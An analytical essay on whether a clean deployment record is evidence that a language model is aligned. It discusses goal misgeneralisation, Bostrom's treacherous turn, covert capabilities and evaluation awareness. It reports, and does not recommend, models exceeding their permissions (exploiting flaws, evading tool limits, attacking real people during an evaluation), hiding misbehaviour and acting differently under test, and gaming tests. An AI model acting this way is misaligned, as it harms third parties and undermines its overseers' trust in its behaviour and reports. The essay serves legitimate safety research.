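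Anthropic argues from the lack of warning signs as well as the lack of catastrophes, because somebody would surely have noticed many failed attempts to cause one. This makes its argument better than a simple count of catastrophes, but the argument depends on the models being unable to hide their goals.

The distinction between unwilling and unable matters for current models too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a METR review of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. If they are right, much of the reassurance will not carry over to a more capable successor, even one with the same training and goals.

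### New uses

The record can also lose its relevance while the model stays the same. In 1993, John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described how engineers can build an operational profile by listing the operations a system performs and estimating how often each occurs, and then test in those proportions. This works for a telephone exchange, whose designers decided what it would do. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, because users can type anything, other companies build products on the model, and developers connect it to new tools. A clean record also changes the profile, because people who have had no trouble with a model start to give it harder tasks and check its work less.

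Suppose a billion conversations have passed without a catastrophe, and in one of every 100,000 the model could change a critical computer system. Only 10,000 conversations then test that kind of work, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate of about one in 3,300. If such work grows to 1% of the next billion conversations, a failure rate at that bound would produce about 3,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but the rest of the billion conversations provide little evidence of that.

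Anthropic similarly would consider serious harm from sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did. If models routinely did the work of senior engineers with very little oversight, it would consider such harm highly plausible, with the likelihood depending on the models' goals and how closely people monitored them. METR wanted Anthropic to make its assessment explicitly conditional on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale in a way that gave the model more opportunity for sabotage. Such a developer would have the same model but might have worse safeguards.

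Using a model as an agent changes the profile more than a new topic of conversation does. In a chat, a person reads each answer and decides what to ask next. An agent's own actions determine much of what it encounters next, such as an error message, a login page or an unprotected file. Replacing the model can therefore change the profile even if users assign the same tasks. Long tasks also reach situations that short ones never do, so a billion ten-step conversations contain no example of what a model does after 5,000 steps, when the obvious methods have failed. Small risks also accumulate. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of a seriously harmful action, independent of the others, the chance of at least one is 0.1% over ten steps but 39% over 5,000.

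Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes kinds of behaviour that would have been impossible for a model that only writes text in a chat window, however many people talked to it. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal and considered them much less serious than the break-ins.

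Some evidence suggests that good behaviour carries over. In February, Anthropic reported that its past models had not changed in major, safety-relevant ways as they moved from internal tests to use by staff, then to ordinary and high-stakes use outside. Problems that users noticed had generally appeared in tests first. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code to satisfy particular tests instead of solving the problem, both before and after release. This suggests that a model's habits partly carry over between settings. The evidence is weaker for work that models had barely begun to do, especially where few people were watching.

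### Learning from failures in use

OpenAI draws a more optimistic lesson from surprises. In July 2026 it reported that internal use of a long-running model, one that works on a task by itself for an extended time, had revealed failures that earlier tests missed. OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, the policy of introducing systems in stages and using what goes wrong at each stage to improve the next.

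There is a good case for the policy. Test designers cannot foresee everything users will do, and a developer that holds a model back until it seems perfect may discover its faults only after it has become much more powerful. Early use can reveal those faults while the model is still weak and few people depend on it. In the GPT-4o episode, for example, users spotted the problem within days and OpenAI could restore the previous version.

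But the long-running model also counts against relying on a clean record, because the failures would have been less of a surprise if experience with earlier models had been a good guide. They came to light in internal use, so the case is better evidence for a closely watched trial than for wide release. Iterative deployment relies on failures to show the developer what to fix, unlike the proven-in-use argument, which rests on their absence.

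People can learn from a failure in use only if they survive it, notice it and correct its cause before it happens again on a larger scale. Sycophancy met these conditions, but other failures might not. The first failure could be a catastrophe, and correcting its cause would not help the people already harmed. A weakness that a model had hidden in important software would remain after the developer withdrew the model, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall every copy.

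Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that smaller failures usually come before large ones. The Hugging Face breach, for instance, led OpenAI to extend its monitoring before anything worse had happened. Early warnings are probably common with models that cut corners or overstep their instructions, because they do so on small tasks as well as large ones. Iterative deployment gives less protection if a model behaves well until a harmful action is likely to succeed, or if its abilities grow so much in one step that the first serious failure is already beyond control. Developers can decide how many people use a model at each stage, but they have less control over how much more capable the next model will be.

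## Can a model with the wrong goals keep a failure-free record?

A model may do what people want because it has the goals they intended, or because some other goal has so far led to the same actions. Users see the actions but not the goals, so a failure-free record can distinguish these cases only if it includes situations where the two goals would lead to different actions. Those situations may not have come up yet, or the model may recognise them and hide its goal.

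### Goals that fit the record by accident

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal that was also consistent with its training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

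Their best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places after training, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

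A success rate can hide this kind of error. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It kept moving right past the coin instead of seeking it out.

The goal "go to the end wall" would also have fitted the training levels. To test whether the agent had learned it, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall, and it did so in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Testing the agent on more levels of the original kind could never have shown which goal it had learned. But placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin.

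That 2% gives some support to the failure-free record, because people use language models in situations far more varied than a game's levels. But variety helps only if it includes situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior. The CoinRun levels already differed in almost everything except the position of the coin. Language models have handled every sort of topic and user, but they have been in very few situations where they could have acted against people and succeeded.

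Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their definition requires the system to be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation, since otherwise it has just failed at the task. Its behaviour must fit some other goal, but it doesn't need to want anything or represent a goal internally.

In one of their experiments, an agent's wrong goal became visible simply because the agent grew more skilled. The agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left, so the best strategy was to chop sustainably. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible both required it to chop more. As it improved, it cut down all the trees in most of its environments, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. In a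 version where trees could not return once they were all gone, the agent cut them all down.

Shah and colleagues also found a harmless case in Gopher, an early language model. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns well, but when a sum had none, it asked questions such as "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

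A more serious incident in July 2026 may have a similar explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was evaluating the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though less prominently.

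Järviniemi and colleagues describe these as failures of alignment, but do not attribute them specifically to goal misgeneralisation. A model that had learned to complete the exercise regardless of the consequences would do no harm while every target was simulated, and could behave this way once some targets were real. But the model may instead give too little weight to harm when it has a task to finish.

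In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a general form of this problem, "proxy misalignment", in which training examples that each look harmless together teach the wrong lesson. It expected this to be less severe than other kinds of misalignment because it saw no reason for the resulting behaviour to be strategic, covert or consistent across contexts. That seems reasonable, since the CoinRun agent made no attempt to hide its mistake. Anthropic's main concern was that a rare harmful tendency might appear in a situation that also happened to offer a good opportunity for harm, which it thought unlikely but possible.

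### The treacherous turn

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes an AI that behaves well strategically. Its goals conflict with human interests, and it understands that people would change it or switch it off if they found out. While it is weak, it would lose an open conflict, so cooperating is the best way to pursue its goals. Once it is strong enough that people can't stop it, it no longer has a reason to cooperate. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

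The scenario challenges the proposal to watch an AI in a closed environment and release it if it behaves well. Bostrom replies that good behaviour there is "a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2021, *Treacherous turns in the wild*). Behaving well there helps an AI achieve almost any final goal, so it is little evidence of which goal the AI has.

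Bostrom also imagines how a society could be misled over several decades. AI systems take over driving, factory work and some military tasks. There are accidents at first, such as a driverless truck that swerves into traffic or a drone that fires on civilians. Investigators attribute them to errors of judgement, and better systems make fewer of these errors. People conclude from long experience that smarter AI is safer. By then, companies and governments have invested heavily, and those who predicted disaster have been wrong many times. When researchers build a system much more intelligent than its predecessors, it passes every test of cooperation, and they release it.

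The record in this story is accurate. The early accidents came from incompetence, and greater intelligence did reduce them. But deliberate harm needs competence to succeed, so a falling rate of accidents caused by incompetence is not evidence about deliberate harm.

Bostrom adds that the turn need not involve deception. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. While its abilities are modest, it can do this only by being helpful. Later it works out that it could achieve the goal more reliably by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Its good behaviour was sincere. Like the tree-chopping agent's sustainable-looking behaviour, it ended because greater skill made a new option available.

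Muehlhauser found a crude real example in an old experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during the test and resume afterwards. Selection for passing the test produced this behaviour, although the organisms had no plan and no understanding of Ofria's intentions. The example shows that test-dependent behaviour can arise without anyone intending it, but it is not evidence that a language model has long-term aims.

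### What a clean record is worth

The dispute is about a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. If the ratio is one, the evidence favors neither hypothesis.

Take an illustrative example, in which a failure means any clear sign of dangerous goals. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a model has hidden bad goals, and a sound model would keep a failure-free record 99% of the time. If a bad model would keep one only 20% of the time, the record is about five times as likely to come from a sound model. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is bad falls to

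(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 2%

If a bad model would also keep a failure-free record 99% of the time, the ratio is one and the chance stays at 10%.

| Chance that a bad model keeps a failure-free record | Likelihood ratio in favour of a sound model | Chance that the model is bad, given the record |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.8 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 5.0 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 1.0 | 10% |

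A longer failure-free record does not necessarily show that a model has the right goals. Suppose one in five models with the wrong goals could hide them indefinitely, and the rest would eventually reveal them. A longer record would rule out the models that reveal their goals, but the chance that the model has the wrong goals would never fall below about 2%, even after billions of conversations.

The treacherous turn is also no reason to raise the starting figure. Even if a bad model were certain to keep a failure-free record, the chance that the model in this example is bad would rise only from 10% to 10.1%. Someone who already thinks dangerous goals are very unlikely can accept Bostrom's whole argument and remain unworried. They would need grounds for that belief other than good behaviour, such as knowledge of how training shapes goals.

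### Would clumsy deception show first?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed in 2015 that a "sordid stumble" is more likely than a treacherous turn. He argued that deception is difficult, and that an AI with bad values would probably reveal them to people before it became good enough at hiding them. Until then, it would have little chance of keeping a failure-free record.

Recent models provide some support for this. They have deceived users and broken into real systems, but investigators could usually reconstruct what happened. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that current systems "still seem relatively bad at concealing their misbehavior" from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. Most of that misbehavior seems aimed at finishing a task. If current models also had coherent long-term plans against people, we would expect to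 see some equally clumsy signs of those plans.

But Goertzel's reply works only if the warning comes early and people respond well to it. A model could acquire dangerous goals late, when it is already skilled at deception, and never go through a clumsy stage. Developers may also respond to a stumble by training the model until the visible behaviour stops. This training could correct the goal or teach the model to avoid getting caught, and the record would look equally good either way. In Bostrom's story, people also see early accidents but draw the wrong lesson from them. The possibility of a stumble is therefore a good reason to investigate small failures closely, but a weaker reason to be reassured once they stop.

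### Would Bostrom's argument rule out learning from experience?

The philosopher John Danaher raised a different objection in 2015, comparing Bostrom with sceptical theists, who defend belief in a good God by arguing that humans can't judge whether God has reasons for allowing evil. Critics reply that anyone who accepts this can no longer infer anything about God's purposes from events in the world. Danaher thought Bostrom faced a similar problem, because if a hostile AI would also behave well, ordinary induction about AI fails and no amount of experience could count as evidence of safety. He argued that this could be a reason to reject Bostrom's position or a further reason to share his alarm.

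Danaher is right about an AI that could conceal anything, because no observation of its behaviour could distinguish it from a safe one. But this limit on learning from experience applies only to failures that a model would have both a motive and the ability to conceal. Tidy accounts are similarly better evidence of a bookkeeper's arithmetic than of their honesty. We can still learn from experience how often a model gives wrong medical advice or crashes a program, since it has no obvious reason to hide those errors.

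Researchers can also get evidence about a model's goals without relying on its voluntary good behaviour. They can examine its internal activity or study how changes in training affect what it learns. They can also test whether it can hide its goals. If it can't, induction from its behaviour works much as usual.

### The argument from limited abilities

Anthropic's case depends on that last point. Claim 1 of its August 2026 report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine or evade the oversight used to judge them and leave no evidence. If that is true, a bad model would probably have been caught, so the absence of warning signs is informative. The continuity argument, which extends this reassurance from older models to newer ones, depends on the same claim.

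In April, Anthropic assessed such abilities in Mythos Preview by considering whether the model could reason without leaving a readable trace, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively when it mattered.

Anthropic also conceded Bostrom's central point. To avoid getting caught, a model might do nothing harmful, or only things that would go unnoticed for many months. In that case, good behaviour in high-stakes use would not be sufficient evidence of alignment. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that models at or below the level of Opus 4.6 would adopt this strategy without an earlier failure revealing the danger. Goertzel's argument is similar.

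A model that could hide its goals might also hide its ability to do so. That ability is still easier to test than the goals themselves, because testers can instruct a model to keep a secret and see how well it does, whereas they couldn't trust its answer if they told it to reveal its real goals. A model would already need considerable skill at deception to fail such tests convincingly, so frequent testing during training has a reasonable chance of detecting that skill as it develops, unless it appears suddenly. In August, Anthropic listed the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes among the limitations of its assessment.

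In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk mainly to limited capabilities and called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions and Anthropic made no redactions. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

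If we trust the record mainly because models have limited ability to hide their goals, it becomes weaker evidence as models improve. In the table, the remaining risk is 0.6% for a model that could hide its goals 5% of the time and 5.3% for one that could do so half the time, although both have failure-free records.

It may also be hard to tell when the change occurs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AISI report, describes pre-release tests of new models, which indicate that many of the properties that make misbehaviour detectable are weakening, some faster than the team expected. These trends do not show that current models can hide dangerous goals,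 but they make it risky to assume that an assessment from last year still holds.

### Models that recognise tests

Developers could try to expose bad goals by giving a model an apparent chance to act on them. This works less well if the model recognizes that it is, or may be, under test. Such recognition, called evaluation awareness, has become common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

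*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a stricter measure that Anthropic used. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity went through each test transcript, and a judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored six or more out of ten in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The 96% figure is higher, as expected, because it counts cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test.

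A model's comments can understate how often it recognizes evaluations. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor correctly identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

Some experiments suggest that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. Cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect for Mythos 5.2. The question is also open for the July attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)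 reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

None of this shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in deployment. To learn that from the 96% figure, we would also need to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary use. If it suspects one just as often then, it can't tell tests from ordinary use, and any good behaviour that depends on suspicion should extend to real users. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse, as it may have done when Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a system that can recognise tests and is capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and act differently once deployed. That is a reason not to rely on good test results alone, but it doesn't show that any current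 model is doing this.

Evaluation awareness makes records of real use more valuable in one respect, because most users are not running tests. But a model with bad goals would behave well even when it did not suspect a test, if it judged that a harmful action would fail or that somebody would notice. In nearly all ordinary conversations, that judgement would be correct.
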